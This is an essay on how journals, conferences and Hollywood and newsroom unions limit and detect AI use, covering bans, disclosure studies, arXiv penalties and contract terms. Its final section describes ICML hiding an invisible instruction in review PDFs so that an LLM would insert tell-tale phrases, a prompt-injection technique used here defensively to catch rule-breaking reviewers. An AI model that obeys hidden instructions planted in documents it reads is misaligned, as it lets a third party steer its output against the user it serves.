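
In October 2026 several Chinese journals announced that they would refuse manuscripts written with any help from AI, even polishing, according to Zhong (钟) (2026), *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (roughly, "Several journals refuse AI help with manuscripts, even polishing"). The editors of *Wutai Mountain Research* had found altered quotations, invented sources and made-up historical facts in some submissions. They now reject anything generated, rewritten, polished or translated with AI, and may refuse the author's later work too. Three journals at Shenyang Normal University adopted a similar ban for the time being. They complained that more and more authors were using AI without disclosing it, which suggests that they chose a ban partly because disclosure had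 failed.

Another journal, *Qingnian Xuebao*, argued that an idea cannot be separated from the words that express it, so a text written with AI does not fully show the author's own thinking. Its editors admitted they could not reliably identify AI text, even in articles they had already published.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, moved from disclosure to a ban much faster. In December 2025 it announced that works written entirely by an LLM were ineligible, but that authors who had used one while writing could stay on the ballot if they disclosed it, leaving voters to decide how much it mattered. Many writers objected, and the board apologised and rewrote the rule to exclude any work written wholly or partly with an LLM. Nominees must still disclose whether they used one at any point in the writing process, but the association now disqualifies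 those who did.

A rule like this relies on people to report themselves and then punishes them for it. It may still work for the Nebulas, because getting caught in a lie could ruin a nominated author's reputation among readers and other writers. A journal that receives thousands of manuscripts from strangers can't count on reputation to keep them honest.

The case for a ban also depends on what the body is judging. A prize for fiction rewards the writing itself, so it matters who did the writing. A medical journal mostly judges whether a drug works, and using a chatbot to correct the grammar of a trial report does not change the answer. *Qingnian Xuebao* is closer to the Nebulas, if its editors are right that in their field the argument and the wording are the same thing.

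Banning all AI use makes detection simpler in one way. AI-text detectors, which estimate from the wording whether AI wrote a text, generally cannot distinguish a paragraph composed by a chatbot from an author's own paragraph that a chatbot tidied up. The organisers don't need to know which happened if the rule forbids both, but if it allows tidying, a positive result proves very little.

Even a strict ban needs exceptions. Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI and owns a company that sells services to authors, pointed out in the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that common office software now includes AI, so authors may use it without realising. For this reason, the stricter of ICML's two reviewing policies exempts inadvertent use through web search and spell checkers.

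There is little evidence that bans change behaviour. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 29,544 reviewer comments sent to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. The journals banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, and the number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 that quarter. (The paper describes this as a drop of more than half, but those counts give a drop of about 26%.) The number then began to rise, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of comments. A drop of twelve comments could easily be chance, so the ban may have had no effect.

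In the same study, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to use generative AI. This suggests that a journal that bans authors from polishing their text with AI mostly burdens researchers writing in a second language, who must then pay a human editor or submit weaker prose.

### Responsibility for errors

arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, lets authors use AI but holds them responsible for the result. In May 2026 it clarified the penalty. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM had produced, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave two examples of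 such evidence: references to papers that do not exist, and remarks from the chatbot that the author forgot to delete, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers.

Dietterich said that after the year is over, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that only some authors will face this condition, depending on why arXiv suspended them, and that it will typically end after three accepted papers.

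This kind of rule is much easier to enforce fairly than a ban. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so organisers do not have to guess from an author's style whether a chatbot wrote the text. A researcher who translates a paper with a chatbot and then checks it carefully does not risk a penalty.

The rule should also deter people even if arXiv rarely punishes anyone, because obeying it takes little work. Suppose it takes three hours to check a paper's references, and a year without arXiv is as bad for the author as losing 300 hours of work. Then a 1% chance of punishment is enough, since 1% of 300 hours is three hours. The real loss may be large in computer science. Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist, told Times Higher Education that having a complete paper on arXiv can confer status by itself in that field.

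Richardson doubted that arXiv could punish enough people. A study by Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, had found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson took this to mean that thousands of manuscripts with such references would appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. But arXiv does not need to catch them all, provided that authors hear about the bans. If 5,000 manuscripts a year had fake references, acting on 1% of them would mean 50 bans, which seems manageable.

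Paper mills, businesses that sell papers to people who want publications, are harder to deter. Anna Abalkina, a campaigner for research integrity, welcomed the penalty as aimed mainly at the mills. But a ban hurts the customer whose name is on the paper, and the mill can find another.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, as long as they agreed to be listed. This gives them a reason to check each other's work, but it also means that someone who wrote one careful section could lose access for a year because of a colleague's bibliography. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv lets the collaboration identify and punish the person responsible, though it may suspend that person as well.

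The rule's main weakness is that it catches only visible carelessness. An author can submit a worthless AI-written paper with real references and no stray remarks. Better models will also make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. arXiv has to test each tool for finding suspect papers and put it into use, and the tool soon goes out of date as AI improves and authors adapt. Sigurðsson said that building the tools is not the main difficulty.

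ICLR combined this approach with disclosure for its 2026 conference. Its rules required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs, and banned false claims and fabricated results, with or without AI. The organisers used detectors to pick out suspicious papers, but promised to act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as hallucinated references or false claims. An author who didn't disclose LLM use therefore ran little risk of punishment unless the paper contained visible errors.

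### Showing that you understand the paper

Researchers in theoretical computer science have a different problem, because a proof can look right for many pages and still be empty. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC 2027 allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, every submission is public and names its authors, and an author must explain each paper in a video.

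The committee can enforce these rules without a detector, by counting each author's submissions and checking whether a video is missing. Publishing the names also puts authors' reputations at risk from the day they submit, whereas under anonymous review the risk normally falls only on those whose papers are accepted. Making the video takes an honest author a few hours, and it takes longer for someone who doesn't already know what the paper says.

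A video is still weak proof of understanding, because an author can read out a script that a chatbot wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. The rules also burden researchers who have never used AI, because they too must now let the public see which of their papers STOC rejected.

The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences, despite a limit of five papers per person. The increase shows that such a limit cannot protect reviewers if many more people submit. It does not show that the limit failed, since there might have been even more submissions without it.

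### How disclosure rules have fared

Most journals have chosen disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which made trial registration a condition of publication, now tells authors to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose (*V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*). The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required authors to answer questions about AI since 2023. Its guidance, revised in August 2026, explains which uses authors must disclose and why it prohibits some others, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

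In the largest study of these rules, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025 about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without any declaration. He and Bu found that AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

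They did not try to identify which papers used AI. They estimated the share of AI writing in a whole group of papers from the adjectives in their abstracts. Suppose, hypothetically, that "intricate" appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by AI, and that it appears in 3% of this month's abstracts. If α is the share of AI abstracts, then

0.01 × (1 − α) + 0.11 × α = 0.03

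which gives α = 0.2, or 20%. The actual method considers all the adjectives together and finds the value of α that makes the observed mixture most likely. An estimate like this can be quite accurate for thousands of papers even though it cannot tell an editor anything about a particular one. Three other methods showed similar trends, including counts of words that had suddenly become more common since ChatGPT's release.

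He and Bu concluded that the policies had largely failed to restrain AI use, but almost none of the policies was meant to restrain it. Nearly 97% of the journals that required disclosure allowed AI for writing and editing, so an author who used it heavily and declared it would have obeyed the rule. The 27 journals with bans were too few to analyse separately, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether bans work.

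He and Bu's findings also call for caution because they did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. Some journals may have done so only months before the data ended, while papers already submitted took many more months to appear. Their method also could not distinguish polishing, which most journals allow, from ghostwriting, which some forbid. A rule that had persuaded authors to use AI only for polishing instead of ghostwriting might therefore have looked like a failure.

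Their evidence on disclosure is more damaging. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023, and only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed in the methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. By then they estimated AI writing at roughly 17%, about forty times the disclosure rate. Two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, but those journals made up a similar share of the sample, so the policies may not have prompted many of the disclosures.

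Some authors will have disclosed where He and Bu could not search, since a few journals ask for the declaration in a cover letter or on the submission form, which readers never see. Closer studies of smaller sets of articles also found higher rates. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found disclosures in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%) published in the first seven months of 2025. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of one ophthalmology journal, found them in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) between January 2024 and May 2026.

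### Asking the question directly

Journals get more answers when they ask every author about AI use at submission. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%) to 49 BMJ Group journals, which made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. Most of these authors said they had used AI to improve their writing.

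One likely reason for the higher rates is that authors who used AI can think of leaving a sentence out of the acknowledgements as an oversight, but they would have to lie to tick "no". However, the studies cover different journals and kinds of AI use, so they cannot show how much the form matters.

AlFayyad and colleagues compared their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, and suspected that authors were underreporting. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the surveys asked about AI use in research generally. A scientist who used a chatbot for one paper in five would count as a user in the survey but would need to declare it in only one of the five.

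The cancer journals offer a better comparison, because Evanko and Di Natale tested manuscripts instead of asking people about their habits. The detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release, so nearly all of the 2024 authors it flagged had probably used AI for something, if only translation. The study did not record how many of them had declared it. If authors at the cancer journals declared AI use as often as authors at the JAMA Network and the BMJ Group, between one in eight and one in four of those flagged would have done so. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different journals, but it is well above one in forty.

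*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared detection with disclosure in one journal, *JAMA Network Open*. A detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles published between January 2022 and March 2025. Six of the 195, or 3.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. Some of the others may have been flagged wrongly, since the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of a month's articles before generative AI became popular. It also missed nine of the fifteen articles that did disclose AI help, though the help in those nine may have been light.

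Those fifteen articles are 0.2% of the total. Yet Perlis and colleagues found that authors submitting to the same journal declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts. Part of the difference arises because Wolfrath and colleagues started in 2022, before the journal asked the question, and excluded uses such as writing code. Even so, a twentyfold gap suggests that many declarations stay in the submission system and never reach readers, which defeats a disclosure rule meant to help them judge papers.

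### Why authors stay silent

Authors have good reason to think that disclosing AI use will make people trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. They consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who said nothing. The loss of trust persisted when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory, and it was smaller but still present among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a loss of legitimacy, because people see work done with AI as departing from the way such work ought to be done.

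They also found that people lost even more trust when someone else exposed the AI use. An author therefore has to weigh a small, certain loss of trust from disclosing against a larger loss that happens only if someone exposes the AI use. The condition for deterrence applies here too, and the gain from breaking the rule is avoiding the smaller loss.

Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, disclosing AI use lowers this to 27%, and an author caught not disclosing it loses the paper. Disclosure lowers the chance of acceptance by 3 percentage points and getting caught lowers it by 30, so the author will stay silent unless the chance of getting caught is above 10%. At most journals it is probably far lower. A journal can increase the penalty by retracting papers for undisclosed AI use, but it may find it easier to reduce the harm that disclosure does to an author's chances. It can promise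 that editors will not hold a declaration against the author, and keep reviewers from seeing it until they have made their recommendations.

None of Schilke and Reimann's cases involved an author facing a journal editor, so how much disclosure harms authors in publishing is unknown. Staiman's experience suggests that authors expect the harm to be large. Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers, says they keep quiet mainly because they fear repercussions, since one hostile editor or reviewer can be enough to get a paper rejected. Staiman's own company has seen a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from texts. The company sells such services, so its account is not neutral, but the requests suggest that some authors would rather pay to hide AI use than declare it.

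Other authors don't know what they are supposed to declare. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling. Asking a chatbot to fix a clumsy paragraph could count as either. One early-career researcher told Staiman that they don't report using AI if it only speeds up a task they could have done alone. People who set their own thresholds like this may believe they are complying.

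Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, has less sympathy for authors' reluctance to disclose AI use, which He and Bu had described as a cautious approach. "I would describe it as a lie," Glynn told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, comparing it to hiding a conflict of interest. Glynn also wanted publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. Each account can be true of some authors, and clearer rules would help to tell them apart, since an author who broke a clear rule could no longer claim to have been confused.

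Authors who disclose AI use tend to say little about it. In the medical education journals, Ans and colleagues found the average statement was 43 words long. It typically named the tool, described the use as something like "editing", and affirmed that the authors took responsibility. The researchers called this "safe" disclosure and suspected it was more for show than to inform readers.

### The case for more detail

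William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants a stricter duty to disclose. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. The argument draws on Kretschmer's work for the programme committee of the 2027 Symposium on Discrete Algorithms (SODA), which received about 50% more submissions than expected.

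At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were easy to dismiss. The rest took more work, and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. SODA's committee promises to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, a common policy at such conferences, so a paper like that has a real chance of being accepted. Another team admitted that an LLM had written their submission and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past human referees, and planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

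SODA already had a disclosure rule. Kretschmer calls it so vague and full of holes that it was practically useless: people who broke it wasted reviewers' time and were rarely disciplined, and only a few of those who obeyed it gave enough detail to help. This could be evidence against disclosure rules altogether, because a longer form is unlikely to get truthful answers from people who submit papers they have not read.

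But detail helps the referee of an honest paper, who can spend more time on a proof that came from an LLM than on one the authors worked out themselves. It also makes a dishonest statement riskier. Nobody can easily disprove a claim to have used AI "for editing", but if the authors state that they checked every proof in the appendix, a referee can ask them about one. Kretschmer's essay opens with a detailed disclosure that names the model, lists its uses (including finding legal precedents and recalling words), and states that a human did all the writing.

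A more detailed disclosure takes longer to write and gives a hostile reviewer more to object to. Staiman warns that full compliance with some existing rules can already take hours. A duty to disclose in detail therefore makes most sense in fields like mathematics, where the information changes how a referee reads the paper. A medical journal that mainly wants to know whether a chatbot corrected the English would gain little from it.

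### Letting people choose

Conferences also need rules for reviewers, who disagree about AI even more sharply than editors do. Before settling its 2026 policy, ICML surveyed 500 people who had reviewed for it the year before, and 74 replied. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban on LLMs in reviewing, while about 30% strongly preferred a more permissive rule. As authors, they split about evenly on whether to require the ban for reviews of their own papers. With so few replies, these figures are rough, but any single rule would clearly have annoyed many volunteer reviewers.

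ICML therefore adopted both a ban, called Policy A, and a permissive rule, called Policy B. Under Policy B, reviewers may use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their writing, as long as the service does not train on what they upload. They may not ask the LLM to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. If a paper's authors demand Policy A, the organisers assign the paper to reviewers who must follow that policy.

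A reciprocity rule stops authors from demanding a policy they would not accept as reviewers. Authors who demand Policy A for their own paper have to accept it themselves when they review for ICML. The rule also secures enough reviewers for those papers, and the reviewers surveyed overwhelmingly considered it fair, which matters to a body that relies on its members seeing its rules as legitimate.

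The organisers had to decide whether Policy B should let reviewers polish their reviews with an LLM. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to do so, and about 40% said they would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, without such help. Agarwal and colleagues knew that allowing it would make some detection tools useless, because a polished review can look like a ghostwritten one. They allowed it anyway, and accepted that they could not realistically enforce some parts of Policy B, such as the privacy requirement. They could still use detectors under Policy A.

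ICML also reserved the right to randomly assign a policy to some of the reviewers who were willing to work under either. It can then compare the two groups' scores and adjust for any systematic difference. This comparison could show whether banning LLMs changes the reviews, whereas none of the studies of disclosure rules was designed to show whether those rules change papers.

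## Writing AI limits into union contracts

A journal can apply its own AI rule to everyone who submits a paper. A union can bind its members in the same way, but the employer, such as a film studio or a newspaper, usually decides whether to use AI. To bind the employer, a union needs a collective agreement, a contract that sets pay and conditions for everyone who does a certain kind of work. Hollywood's writers, actors and directors got AI terms into their agreements in 2023 and added to them in 2026. In 2025 journalists at Politico, an American news outlet, won a ruling that their employer had broken the AI terms in their agreement.

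### Arbitration and strikes

A union that suspects a breach of its agreement files a grievance, a formal complaint. If the two sides cannot settle it, an arbitrator, or private judge, decides. The two sides often agree on the candidates in advance. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the Writers Guild of America reported that it and the studios had added five arbitrators to their Los Angeles panel and agreed on five for New York (WGA, 2026).

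Unions can also strike. American unions usually promise not to strike while a contract lasts, and their right to arbitrate new disputes usually ends with the contract, so they can rarely use both at once. When the screen actors' contract ended in 2023, their union told members that it could strike but could no longer arbitrate new claims (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

In a strike, workers exclude the employer by refusing to work for it. A strike fails if the employer can easily replace them, so unions also have working rules for their members. SAG-AFTRA, which had 160,000 members in 2023, forbids them to act for producers who have not signed its contract. During the 2023 strike, it also ordered members not to promote the studios' films and warned non-members that it would not admit them later if they took work covered by the strike.

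The actors were on strike for 118 days. The writers were on strike for 148 and could return to work on 27 September, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Few people can afford to strike for that long often. A union can strike to get an AI rule into a contract, but it needs arbitration to enforce the rule against one studio over one film.

The major studios negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, so a studio that accepts a limit on AI knows that its main rivals are accepting it too. Towns that banned the ribbon loom could not be sure that rival towns would do the same.

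### The writers' terms

In 2023 writers worried that studios would generate scripts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays substantially less than writing the original, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Under the contract, AI cannot be a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the kind of work that earns a writer pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI script must treat that person as the script's first writer and cannot pay them a rewrite fee, according to the WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

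If, for example, an original script costs a studio $150,000 and a rewrite costs $50,000, the rule removes the $100,000 that the studio would otherwise save on the writer by starting from an AI draft. This lowers *g*, the gain in the deterrence condition, so the guild does not have to catch many offenders. A studio could still hide where a draft came from, but somebody would have to claim to have written it.

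The studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them contains AI-generated text, and it cannot require them to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio consents and they follow its policies.

These terms protect the pay of writers whom studios hire, but they do not ban AI scripts or require studios to hire a writer for every film. Studios have another reason to be careful with AI scripts, because American law does not grant copyright in text written entirely by a machine. In 2023 the guild and the studios did not settle whether AI may be trained on guild members' scripts. The guild reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

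In 2026 the guild won the right to be notified of some AI training deals (WGA, 2026). A company must notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts to an unaffiliated company, for compensation, to train a publicly available commercial AI system. The guild can then request a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". A studio does not have to notify the guild if it trains a model for its own use or licenses scripts to a sister company. The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so the guild may learn of a deal after the studio has signed it.

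The guild did not win a veto over these licences or a guaranteed share of the money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that licensing writers' work would become "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems right. The guild had other priorities, including its troubled health fund, for which it won a projected $280 million in new contributions from the companies. A union has limited bargaining power, so pushing for stronger AI terms can mean settling for less on pay and health insurance.

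Members approved the 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to the guild's announcement, WGA (2026). The total of 4,738 votes compares with about 8,500 for the 2023 contract, which writers voted on after a long strike.

### Digital replicas

Actors faced two threats: a studio might copy a real actor or invent one. A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), that year's agreement, generally requires a producer to get the performer's consent before using a replica, with a "reasonably specific" description of the intended use. Performers must sign or initial the consent separately, so a producer can't hide it among other terms. The producer must also give them 48 hours' notice of a scan, or tell them at booking if it hires them less than 48 hours before. To reuse a background actor's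 replica in another film, the producer must ask again, and it cannot get that permission when it first hires the actor.

Producers don't need consent for ordinary editing, or if the scene stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". A bigger weakness is that a producer may refuse to hire anyone who won't agree to a scan, as SAG-AFTRA acknowledges in its *FAQs on AI*. The union points out that producers could already do this, and that actors now at least learn about it in advance. But a right to refuse is much more useful to a star than to an extra, whom the producer can easily replace.

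The 2026 agreement closed several gaps, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Because producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage, the parties agreed to give such replicas the same protection as those made from scans. For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. They must also have an "articulable business reason" for scanning someone, although they don't have to volunteer it.

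Another new term bars producers from using a replica during a strike wherever they would need consent and the actor could refuse to work. If studios could keep filming with replicas, a strike would cost them much less. In 2023 the union had accepted that producers could keep using a replica during a strike, within the limits of any consent the actor gave beforehand. The new term may still be hard to enforce, because actors generally strike after a contract has ended, and by then they may have lost the right to arbitrate. The union might have to go to a court or the federal labour board, or make compensation a condition of returning to work.

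### "Significant additional value"

The contract defines a synthetic performer as a character made with generative AI that looks like a real person but not like anyone identifiable. No person voices it, and no actor has the part. In 2023 producers agreed only to notify the union before using one in place of an actor, and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". After bargaining in good faith, a producer could use the synthetic performer.

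Many people expected the union to demand for 2026 that studios using synthetic performers pay into a fund what human actors would have earned. Hollywood called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it, arguing that their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Advertisers had already accepted something similar. According to DLA Piper (2025), the union's 2025 contract for commercials requires a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside a human one to pay 1.5 session fees plus benefit contributions, and in some cases the fees for later use.

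The studios accepted a test instead. They declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer has to show that it adds this value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. Including the replica makes the test much stricter. A producer might say that a stunt is too dangerous for a person, but a replica of a union actor can do it just as safely, and the actor gets paid.

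The producer first decides whether a synthetic performer is worth proposing. If so, it must notify the union and negotiate. If they disagree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the whole process to take about a month, a delay that is itself inconvenient for a producer with a studio booked.

Under the 2023 terms, an arbitrator could award only money and could not order a producer to recast a part or withdraw a film. In 2026 the union won the right to seek damages that are "not necessarily" limited to what an actor would have earned. Larger awards could deter violations. If a producer saves $10,000 by not hiring an actor and the worst penalty is $10,000, breaking the rule is profitable on average unless the producer is certain to be caught. If an arbitrator might award $40,000, a 25% chance of having to pay is enough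 to deter. However, the contract leaves the amount to the arbitrator, and the first award may be small.

The parties also did not define "significant additional value". The most obvious dispute is whether saving the producer money adds value to the film, since a producer could say it spent the savings on better effects. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the uncertainty is "itself a deterrent", because a company cannot know how an arbitrator will rule. That is plausible while nobody has tested the clause. But the union cannot know either, and if an arbitrator accepted a weak justification, other producers would copy it. A fixed fee like the one for commercials would be easier to enforce, because the two sides would have little to argue about.

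Actors ratified the 2023 contract with 78.33% approval on a turnout of 38.15%. They ratified the 2026 contract with 91.42% approval on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Although the approval rate rose, the share of eligible members who voted yes fell from about 30% to 18%. The lower turnout does not necessarily mean that members cared less about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* notes that everyone expected the deal to pass and that a strike never seemed likely.

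In 2023, the directors' union won a statement that AI is not a person. Its 2026 agreement strengthened directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026). The studios also agreed to be open about their use of AI and about licensing directors' work to train AI, and to fund a programme to teach directors new skills.

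### The Politico case

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must have human oversight and meet the newsroom's ethical standards.

That year Politico began publishing "Live Summaries", AI-written accounts of events such as the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The union filed its first grievances in August. Politico also offered paying subscribers the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which produced policy reports of about 500 words with headlines and citations to its journalists' articles. According to TokenRing (2025), one report described lobbying by a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild", and another treated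 *Roe v. Wade* as current law. Politico reportedly argued that the contract did not cover the tool because engineers had built it outside the newsroom.

The hearing took place on 11 July 2025, according to Roush's *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (2025). The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's account, lists the findings. Politico had not given the union proper notice of either product or a chance to bargain. It had put the summaries near the top of its homepage without a human editor and left the errors uncorrected. Nobody in the newsroom had reviewed the reports. The arbitrator concluded that AI, used in this way, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

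After the ruling established the breach, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The union won completely, but slowly. Fifteen months passed between the first grievance and the ruling, and by then the political events the AI had summarised were long over. A company that wanted to try out an AI product for a year might accept having to shut it down afterwards.

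The case was easier to prove than most breaches of a journal's AI rule. Politico had launched the summaries as an AI product, so nobody had to guess from the wording whether AI had written them. The arbitrator could check whether the company had given 60 days' notice, and didn't have to decide how much AI is too much. A duty to notify and bargain is modest, but it is much easier to judge than a standard like "significant additional value".

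### What the contracts miss

American labour law also generally entitles a union to the information it needs from an employer to enforce its contract, and the writers' 2026 agreement expressly preserves that right. A journal editor has no similar right to see an author's conversations with a chatbot. The studios must also meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI.

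But a union has to know what to ask about. Politico's journalists could see the summaries on their own homepage, and a film with a synthetic lead actor will be hard to hide, but most uses are less visible. A studio executive can use AI to assess scripts or sketch out a plot without leaving a trace on the screen, and companies seldom publish the terms of licences to train AI on old scripts. The guild depends on the companies to report such licences, and a company that doesn't want to discuss payment has a reason to read the clause narrowly.

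The contracts also do little about members who secretly use AI. A screenwriter who pastes a scene into a chatbot without permission breaks the company's rules, but the guild represents that writer and has little reason to investigate. The studio has more reason to care, because it wants to own the copyright, but it has the same trouble detecting AI as a journal does.

A union can do very little outside its contracts. SAG-AFTRA said it did not seek a ban on AI partly because it cannot control companies with which it has no agreement. A union's power can also be limited at companies that have signed. Studios can already make "vertical" dramas, short serials for phones, on looser terms than ordinary television. If a studio starts making them in earnest, the union may ask for talks. If the talks fail, the 2026 agreement lets the union publish recommendations for actors negotiating on their own.

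Unions also exist to protect their members, as craft guilds did, and the public benefits only when its interests match theirs. They did at Politico, where false reports misled readers and embarrassed the journalists whose work the reports cited. If the AI tools had been accurate and had put reporters out of work, readers might have been happy, but the union would have had just as much reason to object.

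American law reinforces this focus on jobs. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but can decline to discuss most other subjects. A union of engineers at a frontier developer could probably insist on talks about whether AI will replace its members, but probably not about whether the company's next model is safe to release.

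## Detecting AI use that breaks the rules

Politico's journalists never had to prove that AI had written the summaries, but the organisers of a journal or conference usually have only a finished text from which to work out whether AI helped to write it. They can plant something in advance that will reveal AI use, or run an AI-text detector afterwards. Either method can miss people who broke the rule or flag people who kept it. A determined person can evade any method, so organisers can't tell from the number caught how many people broke the rule. The methods differ more in how often they flag innocent people and in how well anyone can estimate that rate.

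### Planted phrases at ICML

In 2026 ICML hid an instruction for LLMs in the PDF of every paper it sent to reviewers. The instruction, which human readers could not see, was to include two particular phrases in the review. Agarwal and colleagues drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000.

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2). If a reviewer happened to use two of the phrases, the chance that they were the two hidden in the paper under review would be less than one in ten billion.

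A conference has many reviews, and each may contain several of the phrases by coincidence. Suppose that each of 80,000 reviews, roughly ICML's total, contained six. Six phrases make 15 pairs, so each review would have 15 chances in 14.4 billion of including the right pair. The chance of even one false match across the conference would be about one in 12,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the actual chance of even one false flag among reviewers bound by the ban on LLMs was one in 10,000.

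The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It chooses a phrase at random from a list, so that its guarantee against false flags does not depend on how people write. If the list has W phrases and a human review contains k of them, the chance that the chosen phrase is among them is k/W, however odd the reviewer's style. Looking for words that LLMs are known to favour would instead cast suspicion on every review by someone who naturally likes those words, and people's habits change as they read more AI text. In the researchers' own tests, their method produced no false flags in more than ten thousand reviews.

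ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to use no AI. A person checked each flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just mentioning the hidden text. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

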